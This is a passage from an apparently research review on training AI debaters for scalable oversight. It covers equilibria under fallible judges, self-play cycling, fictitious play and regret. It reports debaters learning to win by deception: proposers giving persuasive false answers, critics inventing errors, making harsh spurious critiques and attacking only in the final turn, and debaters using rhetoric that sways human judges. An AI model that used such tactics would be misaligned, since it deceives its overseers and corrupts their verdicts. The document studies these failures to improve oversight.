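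A frozen attacker differs from a fixed collection of attacks because it can still write new attacks in its old style. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a study of AI agents, the frozen attacker kept generating new tasks throughout training, but letting the attacker learn reduced successful attacks by a further 8.10 and 5.75 percentage points on two safety tests.

In these studies, the attacker supplies the problems that the defender trains on, so an attacker that isn't updated leaves whole kinds of problems out of the training data. In debate, the questions come from elsewhere and the critic affects only the reward. Freezing the critic doesn't change the questions, but it lets some wrong answers go unpenalized. Freezing could therefore do less harm in debate if the critic's blind spots are rare, but more if the proposer can exploit them on every question.

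### Why training and best-of-N gave different answers

The results of Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N study and Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs differ on the value of a frozen critic as well as a learning one. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic improved accuracy on some tasks, and that selecting its best critiques brought no clear further gain. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic was no better than no critic.

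Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. In the training runs, which pooled many attempts at many questions, debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions were too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The small samples don't explain why the frozen critics failed, though.

Arcadia Alignment suggests that its questions may have been too easy for an optimised critic to matter, and accuracy on two of its three task sets was close to the ceiling after a critique and a rebuttal. But the training runs had little room for improvement either, since the baseline's peak was only 4.7 points below the peak with true answers. What the critic has to prove may matter more than how easy the questions are. A single failing input can show that a program is wrong, but in the mathematics runs the judge had to rule on the final answer alone, so a critic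 who found a gap in the reasoning still hadn't shown that the answer was wrong.

The amount of optimisation probably explains why an adapting critic helps late in training. Wu and colleagues' frozen critic took several rounds to become stale, and selection from a fixed pool has no later rounds. But the amount of optimisation alone doesn't explain a frozen critic that is useless from the beginning. If the critic was competent, it should have raised accuracy before the proposer learned to get around it.

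There is stronger evidence for learning across questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the run that used true answers did much worse on new questions than on its training questions, while the run that used the judge's reward showed a smaller gap. They conclude that fooling a judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because a model's exploitable errors are similar across questions. A trick that gets past both a frozen critic and a frozen judge could carry over in the same way during training, but not in best-of-N.

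Critic quality could explain both of the conflicting results. Arcadia Alignment's main critic was a stronger model than its judge. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does, and the debater in the training runs began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems. A frozen critic of about that quality would have added little. This explanation fails if the frozen critics were much stronger models, so the missing detail about them is important.

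A learning critic that shares weights with the proposer also gets better at mathematics during training, so its advantage over a frozen critic may come from greater skill as well as from adapting to its opponent. One could separate the two effects by freezing the critic from the end of a successful run and training a new proposer against it. If the new proposer stayed accurate, a skilled critic would be enough to keep it accurate, even without further learning. If the proposer learned to exploit errors the critic misses and became less accurate, the critic would have to keep learning. Kenton and colleagues do not report this experiment.

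## If the judge makes mistakes, is equilibrium still the right target?

If co-training works perfectly and both debaters reach an equilibrium, each plays as well as it can for one particular judge, because a frozen judge's verdicts are the payoffs. If confident language sways that judge, optimal play includes it. Equilibrium is therefore a good target only if the judge's errors don't give a false answer the highest payoff.

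### The training gap and the judge gap

A model trained by debate can give false answers for two separate reasons. The first is a training gap, where the debaters have not reached equilibrium, perhaps because a frozen critic keeps missing the same kind of lie. The second is a judge gap, where the judge may reward a false answer even at equilibrium. More training and better opponents can close the training gap, but closing the judge gap requires changing the judge or the rules.

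*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It models the human as a function that returns a probability distribution over answers to each question, separate from the procedure that consults the human. The procedure can reduce noise by averaging repeated answers, but this doesn't help if people are wrong in the same direction every time. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list good human input as a separate requirement, alongside those on the debate and its training.

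### When better play gives worse answers

In the four-cell game from the introduction, the false answer's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the critic checks it. Suppose instead that the judge can't follow a careful critique and mostly ignores it, so the false answer still earns 0.8.

| | Generic critic | Checking critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Persuasive false answer | 0.9 | 0.8 |

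The false answer now does better than the honest one against both critics. The critic still prefers to check, because checking lowers the false answer's score from 0.9 to 0.8, so the equilibrium is a false answer facing a careful critic. Training both debaters therefore teaches the proposer to lie and the critic to check, and the proposer has no reason to return to honesty.

Measures of progress within the game would look good throughout, because exploitability falls as the proposer lies more. If the proposer gives the false answer in a share x of debates, its exploitability is 0.2(1 − x), which is 0.18 for a proposer that lies 10% of the time and zero for one that always lies.

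With the other payoffs held constant, the equilibrium switches from honest to dishonest when the false answer's payoff against the checking critic rises above 0.6, the honest answer's payoff against the same critic. A judge that wrongly accepts the false answer 59% of the time after a careful critique still produces a fully honest equilibrium, but at 61% the equilibrium is fully dishonest. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the equilibrium is honest. A judge could reject 99% of ordinary errors and still produce a dishonest equilibrium if one well-defended lie earned more than the truth.

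One response is to stop short of equilibrium on purpose. For example, suppose a base model gives the false answer 10% of the time. After training against the checking critic with a penalty of β = 0.2 for moving away from the base model, it gives the false answer 23% of the time under this judge and 1.5% under the original one. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad judge while keeping much of the benefit of a good one. But the right strength depends on how bad the judge is, and the method relies on the base model being fairly honest.

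### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters in 2026 and tracked proposer accuracy and judge accuracy separately. They used the harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both debaters. The frozen judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the debater model itself in others. They compared four training setups:

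- The true answers set the reward, which should give a ceiling on performance.
- The judge scored the proposer's solution with no critic present, which should give a floor.
- In a two-turn debate, the critic replied once to the solution.
- In a four-turn debate, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then made a final statement.

Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, and 100 steps of the four-turn version cost about $250.

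With the Llama judge, the proposer became more accurate on new questions in all four setups, and both kinds of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling. With the Qwen judge, the setups gave similar results, probably because that judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

Judge accuracy, by contrast, dropped sharply after the first 50 steps in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend more gradually. Transcripts showed that accuracy fell because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by repeatedly calling it incomplete. Wells and colleagues call these attacks spurious critiques. In the four-turn debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could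 no longer reply.

The curves come from a single random seed, and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the lone proposer. Kenton and colleagues add that the debater had nearly mastered these questions before training. They suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened it artificially. When Kenton and colleagues ran their own training with harder questions and word limits on the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer.

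### How a proposer learns from bad verdicts

Answers can improve while the judge gets worse at recognising them, because the proposer learns from differences in reward, not from the overall level. Wells and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the eight debates on a question from each debate's reward. If the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the proposer's training doesn't change.

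Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 80% of the correct solutions and 40% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right 74% of the time. The critic then learns to make spurious attacks, and the acceptance rates fall to 30% for correct solutions and 5% for incorrect ones. Only about half of the verdicts are now right. But a correct solution still earns 0.25 more reward on average than an incorrect one, so training continues to favour correct solutions, though less strongly than before.

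Kenton and colleagues have two results that fit this explanation, both with a judge they deliberately weakened. In one, they told the critic to mislead the judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed it, so the verdicts were worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with a normal critic. In the other, the run with a rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as under the normal judge. The weakened judge's verdicts started out much less informative than the normal judge's but deteriorated at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than how informative the verdicts are.

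This can't continue indefinitely, because once the critic wins nearly every debate, as in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, the proposer has little left to learn from. A longer run of the four-turn debate might have reached that point. Bad verdicts also matter more to a developer who wants to use the judge's verdicts after training, for example to decide which answers to trust.

### A flaw in the rules

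Wells and colleagues attribute the spurious critiques to the protocol. They distinguish choices that determine where training starts, such as prompts and initial weights, from choices that determine where it leads, such as the order of turns and the judge's criteria. Better prompts might delay the spurious critiques, but Wells and colleagues expect long training to remove much of the effect of the starting point. The rules reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, never for being honest, and give it the last word in both kinds of debate. Since the pattern appeared with both judges, they expect it with other models and tasks too.

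The protocol is only part of the explanation, because a spurious critique works only if the judge believes it. Giving the proposer the last word doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the judge either. When Kenton and colleagues tried this with their weakened judge, the proposer began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, so the extra turn was worthwhile.

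### Rhetoric and human judges

People respond to style as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. A model then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or exploiting anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first information one receives. Each of 369 participants judged one of 68 debates, four of which had not been rewritten.

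Rewriting one side's text moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The average includes both cases where that side was right and cases where it was wrong. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and put off none, so untested rhetoric would probably have less effect. But a debater in training goes through a similar selection on a much larger scale.

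The experiment never gave the same technique to both sides. At equilibrium, both debaters would use any rhetoric that works, and the effects might cancel. The judge gap depends on whether rhetoric helps lies more than it helps the truth, which the average over both cases can't show.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like the reverse of the last-word advantage in the runs by Wells and colleagues. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

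### People and models as judges

Training runs use AI judges because people would be too slow. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI judges respond to debates in the same way. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological topic, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life, and another copy argued for a false one. Each made three speeches of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. In consultancy, where only one model argued, the judge also questioned it. Across all conditions, 507 people took part.

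| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained 16 points from debate and nothing from consultancy, but the debate group started ten points lower, below the level of guessing, which weakens the comparison. After the debate it was nine points ahead, a difference that could easily be chance with fewer than 100 people in each group.

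The AI judges already had most of the facts, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. Carro and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the general topic in its instructions. It then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, even though one debater was arguing for the truth. The instructions told the judge to answer from an assigned perspective, so the low scores may reflect instruction-following more than resistance to the debater's arguments.

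If people and models respond this differently, the same speeches earn different payoffs depending on which of them is judging. Debaters trained to equilibrium for an AI judge may then not be at equilibrium for a human judge. A developer who uses an AI judge as a stand-in for people therefore has to check that the two agree on the debates that training produces, as well as on ordinary ones.

### Learning what a fallible judge accepts

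Calculating an equilibrium requires knowing the payoffs, but debaters in training have to learn them from verdicts, some of which may be wrong. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this learning problem on its own. In each round, the proposer answers a yes-or-no question, the debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which judges are possible but not which one they have, and they never see the true answers. The paper counts the proposer's false answers.

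Let d be the number of mistakes that even the best learner can't avoid when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, then for some sets of judges every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and k of them are wrong, the best learner makes about k mistakes plus smaller terms. With d = 10 and k = 20, the number of mistakes can be on the order of 200 in debate, compared with 20 in ordinary online learning. Wrong verdicts do more harm in debate because the learner has no true answers to correct them with.

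This lower bound is a worst case, built from judges that are especially hard to learn, so real judges may be easier to learn. Lechner and colleagues also prove that a randomised method keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16kd. Both bounds apply to debaters that cooperate to find the truth.

The theory raises a problem with rewarding competing debaters for winning. A proposer that always gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument beats every critic. In that worst case, a useless critic does as well as a careful one, so training a critic only to limit its worst-case losses doesn't favor a careful critic over a useless one. In a small example, one critic trained this way leaves the proposer giving the same false answer forever with probability 1/4.

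Lechner and colleagues propose that the critic minimise its regret, which includes only the losses it could have avoided. The number of false answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, and in the same example it averages at most 1.5.

They also construct a case in which competing debaters that minimise regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. They take this as a reason to explore cooperative training. But cooperation assumes the debaters already want to find the truth, which is what debate is supposed to bring about.

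Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran into trouble earlier because their proposer hardly learned anything. They trained models on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, in which the critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities to the proposer's subclaims. The claims were about a long passage, and the proposer kept choosing a subclaim to split until it reached a claim simple enough for a stronger model to check directly.

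Both debaters started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The estimator learned from the stronger model's labels in every iteration, and the proposer updated every fifth iteration. In runs of up to 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half.

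Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that models can learn to play it. That is true in general, but their results are weak evidence for it. The proposer barely moved away from its starting policy, so the experiment didn't test the incentives. They also say that the debaters converged to strategies that exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a proposer that barely changed. Most likely, the models were too small for the task and the rewards were too noisy. In the terms used here, this is a large training gap, and we can't infer anything about the judge gap from it.

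### Stronger judges, panels and penalties

A better judge can help, but it may not be enough. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the stronger judge slowed the growth of spurious critiques but didn't prevent it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above some level of capability, so debate may need a better judge to help at all. But when the debaters are the strongest models available, the best possible judge is another copy of the same model, which may share their blind spots. Giving the judge more to compare isn't a reliable substitute for a better judge. When Kenton and colleagues showed a judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, the proposer learned to fool it faster than in their baseline.

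A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 65% of the time, and seven do so 71% of the time. When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote makes errors more likely. In the table with the biased judge, each judge accepts the false answer 80% of the time after a careful critique. A majority of three accepts it 90% of the time, while the honest answer's payoff rises only from 60% to 65%, so the panel increases the advantage of lying.

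Carro and colleagues' panels fit this pattern. Human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result of any protocol. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. For panels of AI judges, voting brought no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels drawn at random from five models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models.

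Another option, which Wells and colleagues suggest, is to fine the critic for spurious critiques that the proposer can expose. Suppose a spurious critique lowers an honest answer's payoff by 0.3, and the proposer exposes half of these critiques. The fine then has to exceed 0.6 to deter them. But if the judge who fell for the spurious critiques also decides which critiques are spurious, the proposer will call every critique spurious. An outside check, like the test programs that Wu and colleagues ran on code, avoids this problem but exists only for some tasks. Also, unless the proposer receives the fine, the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax guarantee no longer holds.

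Wells and colleagues also propose that both debaters make their final statements at the same time. The critic would then no longer have the last word, but it would still have an incentive to attack correct answers. The researchers don't yet know whether such patches will together produce a sound protocol or whether subtler failures will keep appearing.

### Retraining the judge changes the game

Retraining the judge directly addresses the judge gap. Suppose people label some debates from the game with the biased judge, and the judge learns from these labels to follow careful critiques. The false answer's payoff against a checking critic then falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The value of the game falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the exploitability of a proposer that always lies rises from 0 to 0.4, even though the proposer hasn't changed.

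Changing the judge changes the game, so a debater's old equilibrium strategy may no longer be an equilibrium. The same applies to a best response, because a proposer trained against a frozen critic has adapted to both that critic and the old judge. The debaters therefore have to train again. The text of recorded debates is still usable, but the scores are out of date. The old judge's verdicts now act like wrong verdicts, and if the worst case described by Lechner and colleagues is any guide, a debater that has learned from them may take a long time to recover.

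Retraining can also go too far. A judge that has seen many spurious critiques may learn to discount critiques in general. Suppose the honest answer then earns 0.7 against the checking critic and the false one 0.75. The judge now rejects fewer correct answers, as intended, but the equilibrium answer is false again.

The labels are another difficulty. Wells and colleagues assume that developers will fine-tune the judge to match human labels on a small set of debates. If rhetoric sways the labellers, as it swayed the participants in the detective study, the judge will learn the same weakness. The labelled debates also contain only the arguments that the old judge rewarded. Once the judge changes, the debaters will learn new arguments, so each round of retraining needs fresh labels on debates between the retrained debaters.

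## Why can self-play miss the equilibrium, and what does fictitious play repair?

Even if the judge's equilibrium is mostly honest, two debaters that train against each other may never settle there. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters could learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies once nobody lied. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. They hoped that training would be stable, but knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge to optimal play. Later work on debate still depends on convergence. For example, the 2025 theorems by Brown-Cohen and colleagues are useful for training only if the training method converges to an equilibrium.

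### A cycle through four pairs

The cycle can arise when checking an honest answer lowers the critic's payoff. The earlier game with the rhetorical critic, in which an equilibrium critic can be unsafe to freeze, has this property. The critic must choose its manner before it knows whether the answer is false.

| | Rhetorical critic | Checking critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 0.6 | 0.7 |
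| False answer | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose the debaters take turns switching to a best response, starting with an honest answer and a rhetorical critic.

1. The proposer switches to the false answer, which raises the payoff from 0.6 to 0.9.
2. The critic switches to checking, which lowers it to 0.2.
3. The proposer returns to honesty, which raises it to 0.7.
4. The critic returns to rhetoric, which lowers it to 0.6, and the players are back where they started.

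Every switch is already a best response, so better optimisation doesn't stop the cycle. In the four-cell game from the introduction, the same procedure stopped at honesty and checking, because checking was the critic's better move against both kinds of answer.

In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) attribute this kind of cycling to relearning. A small change in one player's strategy can completely change the other player's best response, which that player then has to relearn.

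At equilibrium one answer in eight is still false, so even perfect training would leave some lying. The odds of a lie equal the critic's loss from checking an honest answer divided by its gain from checking a false one, here 0.1/0.7, or one to seven. If the critic lost only 0.01 by checking an honest answer, about 1.4% of answers would be false. Lies can't disappear, because the critic would then stop checking.

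Averaging the four steps of the cycle doesn't give the equilibrium either. In the average, each player makes each move half the time, and a proposer that lies half the time gets only 0.45 against a critic that always checks. The proposer could guarantee itself 0.6 by always being honest.

The cycle depends on what the critic knows. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that repeated best response reaches an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games where both players see everything, but is not guaranteed to when some information is hidden. A critic that has to check an answer to learn whether it is false is in much the same position as a poker player who can't see an opponent's cards, even though the critic can read the whole transcript.

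### Small steps go round as well

Real self-play changes both policies gradually instead of jumping to a best response. Let x be the share of false answers and q the share of debates in which the critic checks. If both players learn at the same speed, the replicator dynamics used earlier for frozen and learning critics become

d/dt log(x/(1 − x)) = 0.3 − 0.8q

d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = 0.8x − 0.1

The proposer lies increasingly often while the critic checks fewer than 3/8 of debates, and the critic checks increasingly often while more than 1/8 of answers are false. If the proposer starts by giving false answers 10% of the time and the critic starts by checking 20% of debates, the share of false answers swings between about 3% and 30% forever.

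The players circle the equilibrium without reaching it, but their average strategies over a full cycle equal it exactly. Both log-odds return to their starting points, so the right-hand sides must average zero, which means that q averages 3/8 and x averages 1/8.

Finite steps make the cycling worse. Martin and Sandholm use a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the payoff is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps circle around it. With a step size η, each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the players slowly spiral outwards. For the same total amount of learning, cutting the step size to a quarter also cuts the outward growth to about a quarter.

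Kenton and colleagues cut their learning rate by a factor of four to keep debate training stable. To check for cycles, they took proposers and critics from various points in a run with a 100-word limit on critiques, and matched each with opponents from 5% of the run earlier and later. Proposers kept improving against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved against a given proposer for roughly the first 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling.

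This is good evidence against a fast cycle. In the table's cycle, each player's new move always beats the opponent's old one, so the matches would have shown steady gains throughout training, but they didn't. A cycle much longer than the run wouldn't have been visible. We also don't know whether training penalized this critic for checking honest answers. If it didn't, training wouldn't have pushed the critic to stop checking.

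### Best responses to the whole past

Fictitious play makes each player respond to the opponent's whole history instead of its latest move. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and the usual modern version has four steps.

1. In the first round, each player makes an arbitrary move.
2. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far, and treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy.
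3. Both players simultaneously make a best response to those frequencies, add the new moves to the counts, and return to step 2.
4. When the procedure stops, its output is the two sets of frequencies, and not the last pair of moves.

(Brown's own version updated the players' beliefs in a different order, as Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*.)

In the game with the rhetorical critic, the proposer lies whenever checks make up less than 3/8 of the critic's past moves, and the critic checks whenever lies make up more than 1/8 of the proposer's past answers. In the first round below, the proposer is honest and the critic uses rhetoric. An indifferent player repeats its last move. The percentages are cumulative through the end of each row.

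| Rounds | Proposer | Critic | False answers so far | Checks so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Honest | Rhetorical | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | False | Rhetorical | 50% | 0% |
| 3–4 | False | Checking | 75% | 50% |
| 5–25 | Honest | Checking | 12% | 92% |
| 26–62 | Honest | Rhetorical | 5% | 37% |
| 63–68 | False | Rhetorical | 13% | 34% |
| 69–73 | False | Checking | 19% | 38% |

The moves follow the same order as before, but the players no longer spend equal time on each. Three early lies keep the critic checking until round 25, and those checks keep the proposer honest until round 62. As the history grows, changing the frequencies takes more new moves, so each cycle takes longer and shifts the averages less.

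After 1,000 rounds, 13.3% of answers have been false and the critic has checked 41% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 37.5% at equilibrium. The pair's exploitability falls from 0.13 after ten rounds to 0.025 after 100 and 0.0075 after 1,000.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in any finite zero-sum game, the frequencies with which players choose each strategy under fictitious play converge to the set of equilibria.

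### How slowly the averages converge

Robinson's method of proof gives a very slow guaranteed rate. If the players have m and n strategies, exploitability after t rounds is at most proportional to

t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

When each player has two strategies, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. With ten strategies each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving it takes about 262,000 (2^18) times as many.

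In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the exponent −1/2 holds for games of every size. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this for players that may break ties in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the exponent is only −1/3.

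In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that fictitious play can converge arbitrarily slowly. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which exploitability falls with the number of rounds at an exponent of −1/k. At k = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and halving exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. A formal version of the proof was successfully checked in Lean, a proof checker.

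These theorists designed their games to make fictitious play converge slowly, and debate may be much easier. Abernethy and colleagues list several kinds of game in which the faster rate holds, including generalised rock-paper-scissors. Much of the delay also comes from updating in discrete steps. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), the gap in a continuous-time version shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Still, a debater chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, and the general guarantee is practically useless for a game that large.

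### The average policy and the latest one

The convergence theorem applies only to the averages. In the example above, the proposer gives a false answer in every round from 906 to 945. If a developer stopped training at round 920 and deployed the latest proposer, it would always lie, even though the averages are close to equilibrium. These runs of lying also get longer, from 11 rounds to 19, 27, 33 and 40.

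Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain how to play the average of past policies. At the start of each game, the player draws one of them at random and follows it to the end. For a language model, this requires storing every past version and loading a random one for each debate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which trains language models to win human preference comparisons against each other, cites this storage requirement as a reason to prefer methods whose final policy converges.

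Fictitious play also takes a lot of compute. Rudolph and colleagues point out that every round requires a new best response, and that finding one with a neural network means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. A thousand rounds would therefore require a thousand training runs.

The average isn't ideal to deploy either. In this game, about one stored proposer in eight would habitually lie, so users would get a lying version on about one question in eight. A developer who could identify the liars would delete them. The resulting proposer would be slightly exploitable as a debater, since its worst case is 0.6, below the game's value of 0.6375, but that wouldn't matter to anyone deploying it. But debate is meant for questions on which developers can't easily tell which versions are lying.

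### Fitting the average into one network

Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play avoids storing old policies by training two networks for each player. The first learns a best response to the opponents' average play by reinforcement learning. The second imitates the player's past best responses and so represents its average policy. In each game, the player uses the average policy with 90% probability and the best response with 10%, so that the second network keeps getting new best-response moves to imitate.

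The best-response network learns from a window of recent stored games, while the imitation network learns from a reservoir, a fixed-size random sample in which every past move has the same chance of being kept.

In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what exact fictitious play achieves after 1,000 rounds. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method for single-player tasks, stayed highly exploitable, and so did the average of its past play. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent moves, training diverged. This resembles the failure Irving and colleagues feared, because a player that imitates only its recent moves forgets responses it will need again.

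Fictitious play converges more slowly with neural networks. In the game of matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that ordinary fictitious play converged in 200 iterations on this game, while the neural version took more than 3,000.

A debate version could fine-tune a second model on speeches sampled from all earlier debaters. It would have to average whole debates, not individual sentences. Suppose half of the past proposers always gave false answers and defended them with bluster, while the other half always answered honestly but would have conceded if made to defend a lie. Averaging the two policies turn by turn would produce a proposer that lies half the time and then concedes half of those lies. Averaging over whole debates would produce one that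 never concedes, because only the blustering proposers ever have a lie to defend. Heinrich and Silver's method avoids this error by weighting each past policy by how likely it was to reach the situation. Imitating complete transcripts applies the same weighting automatically.

### Updates that pull towards a reference policy

Another approach changes the update so that the latest policy itself converges. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, introduced magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the player chooses the policy π that maximises

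E_π[payoff] − α KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The first term rewards winning. The last keeps the new policy close to the current one, π_t, with step size η. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. This resembles the penalised best response from the discussion of best-of-N, except that the opponent is learning too.

The pull turns the endless circles into an inward spiral. Suppose each debater's magnet is its starting policy, so the proposer's has 10% false answers and the critic's has 20% checks. Adding the pull to the gradual learning rule gives these end points:

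| Strength α | False answers | Checks | Pair's exploitability | Shrinkage of small swings per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 28.6% | 0.09 | about 99% |
| 0.01 | 13.6% | 37.1% | 0.008 | about 40% |
| 0 | No end point | No end point | – | none |

With a strong pull, play settles almost at once but in the wrong place, while a weak pull takes many more cycles but ends near the equilibrium. This trade-off is general. *The Harder Path* (2026) reports that a stronger pull speeds up convergence, and that exploitability at the end point is at most proportional to the pull's strength. *NashDreamer* (2026) adds that with a fixed magnet, the method ends at a quantal response equilibrium, where players still make some mistakes, so exploitability never reaches zero.

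The usual penalty for drifting from the base model already gives self-play debate training some of this protection. But a strong penalty would make training look stable even though it ends some way from equilibrium. In the table, the stronger pull leaves the proposer lying more often than it would at equilibrium, although the magnet it is pulled toward is more honest than the equilibrium.

The magnet can also move during training. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses a running average of the network's past weights as the magnet, because averaging the policies in every possible situation is impractical for a neural network. This gave lower exploitability than a fixed magnet in most of the small games tested, especially those with many useless moves, where a magnet that weights all moves equally keeps pulling the policy toward the useless ones. The averaged network was also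 often less exploitable than the latest one.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* includes a similar weight-averaging method inspired by fictitious play. But averaging two networks' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour, so a network halfway between a liar and an honest debater may not lie half the time. A running average also gives old policies less and less weight, whereas fictitious play weights all rounds equally. When Heinrich and Silver gave recent play a constant weight in exact fictitious play, exploitability levelled off instead of continuing to fall.

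Rudolph and colleagues tested how much the more elaborate methods help by calculating exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, neural fictitious self-play and other specialised methods did not beat ordinary policy-gradient methods with suitable settings, including a stronger push towards randomness than is usual in single-player tasks.

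That result makes neural fictitious self-play look like a poor first choice for debate. But the comparison included only one version of it, and each run stopped at ten million steps. The games had between about 6 and 27 million distinct situations, far fewer than a debate has. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the latest policy converges under a simple form of self-play, but finds that its stability may be limited. It adds a stabilising step and applies the modified method to language models. Its game compares two responses, and neither model has to find the flaw in the other's argument.

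### Regret

Regret is how much more a player could have earned over a whole sequence of games by using the best single strategy in hindsight. If the players have used p_1, …, p_T and c_1, …, c_T, then the proposer's regret is

R_p = max over p of Σ u(p, c_t) − Σ u(p_t, c_t)

and the critic's is

R_c = Σ u(p_t, c_t) − min over c of Σ u(p_t, c).

Divide both by T and add them. The payoffs that the players actually received cancel, which leaves

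(R_p + R_c)/T = max over p of u(p, c̄) − min over c of u(p̄, c),

where p̄ and c̄ are the average strategies. The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average pair. So if both players' regret per game shrinks to zero, their averages approach an equilibrium, whatever learning methods they use.

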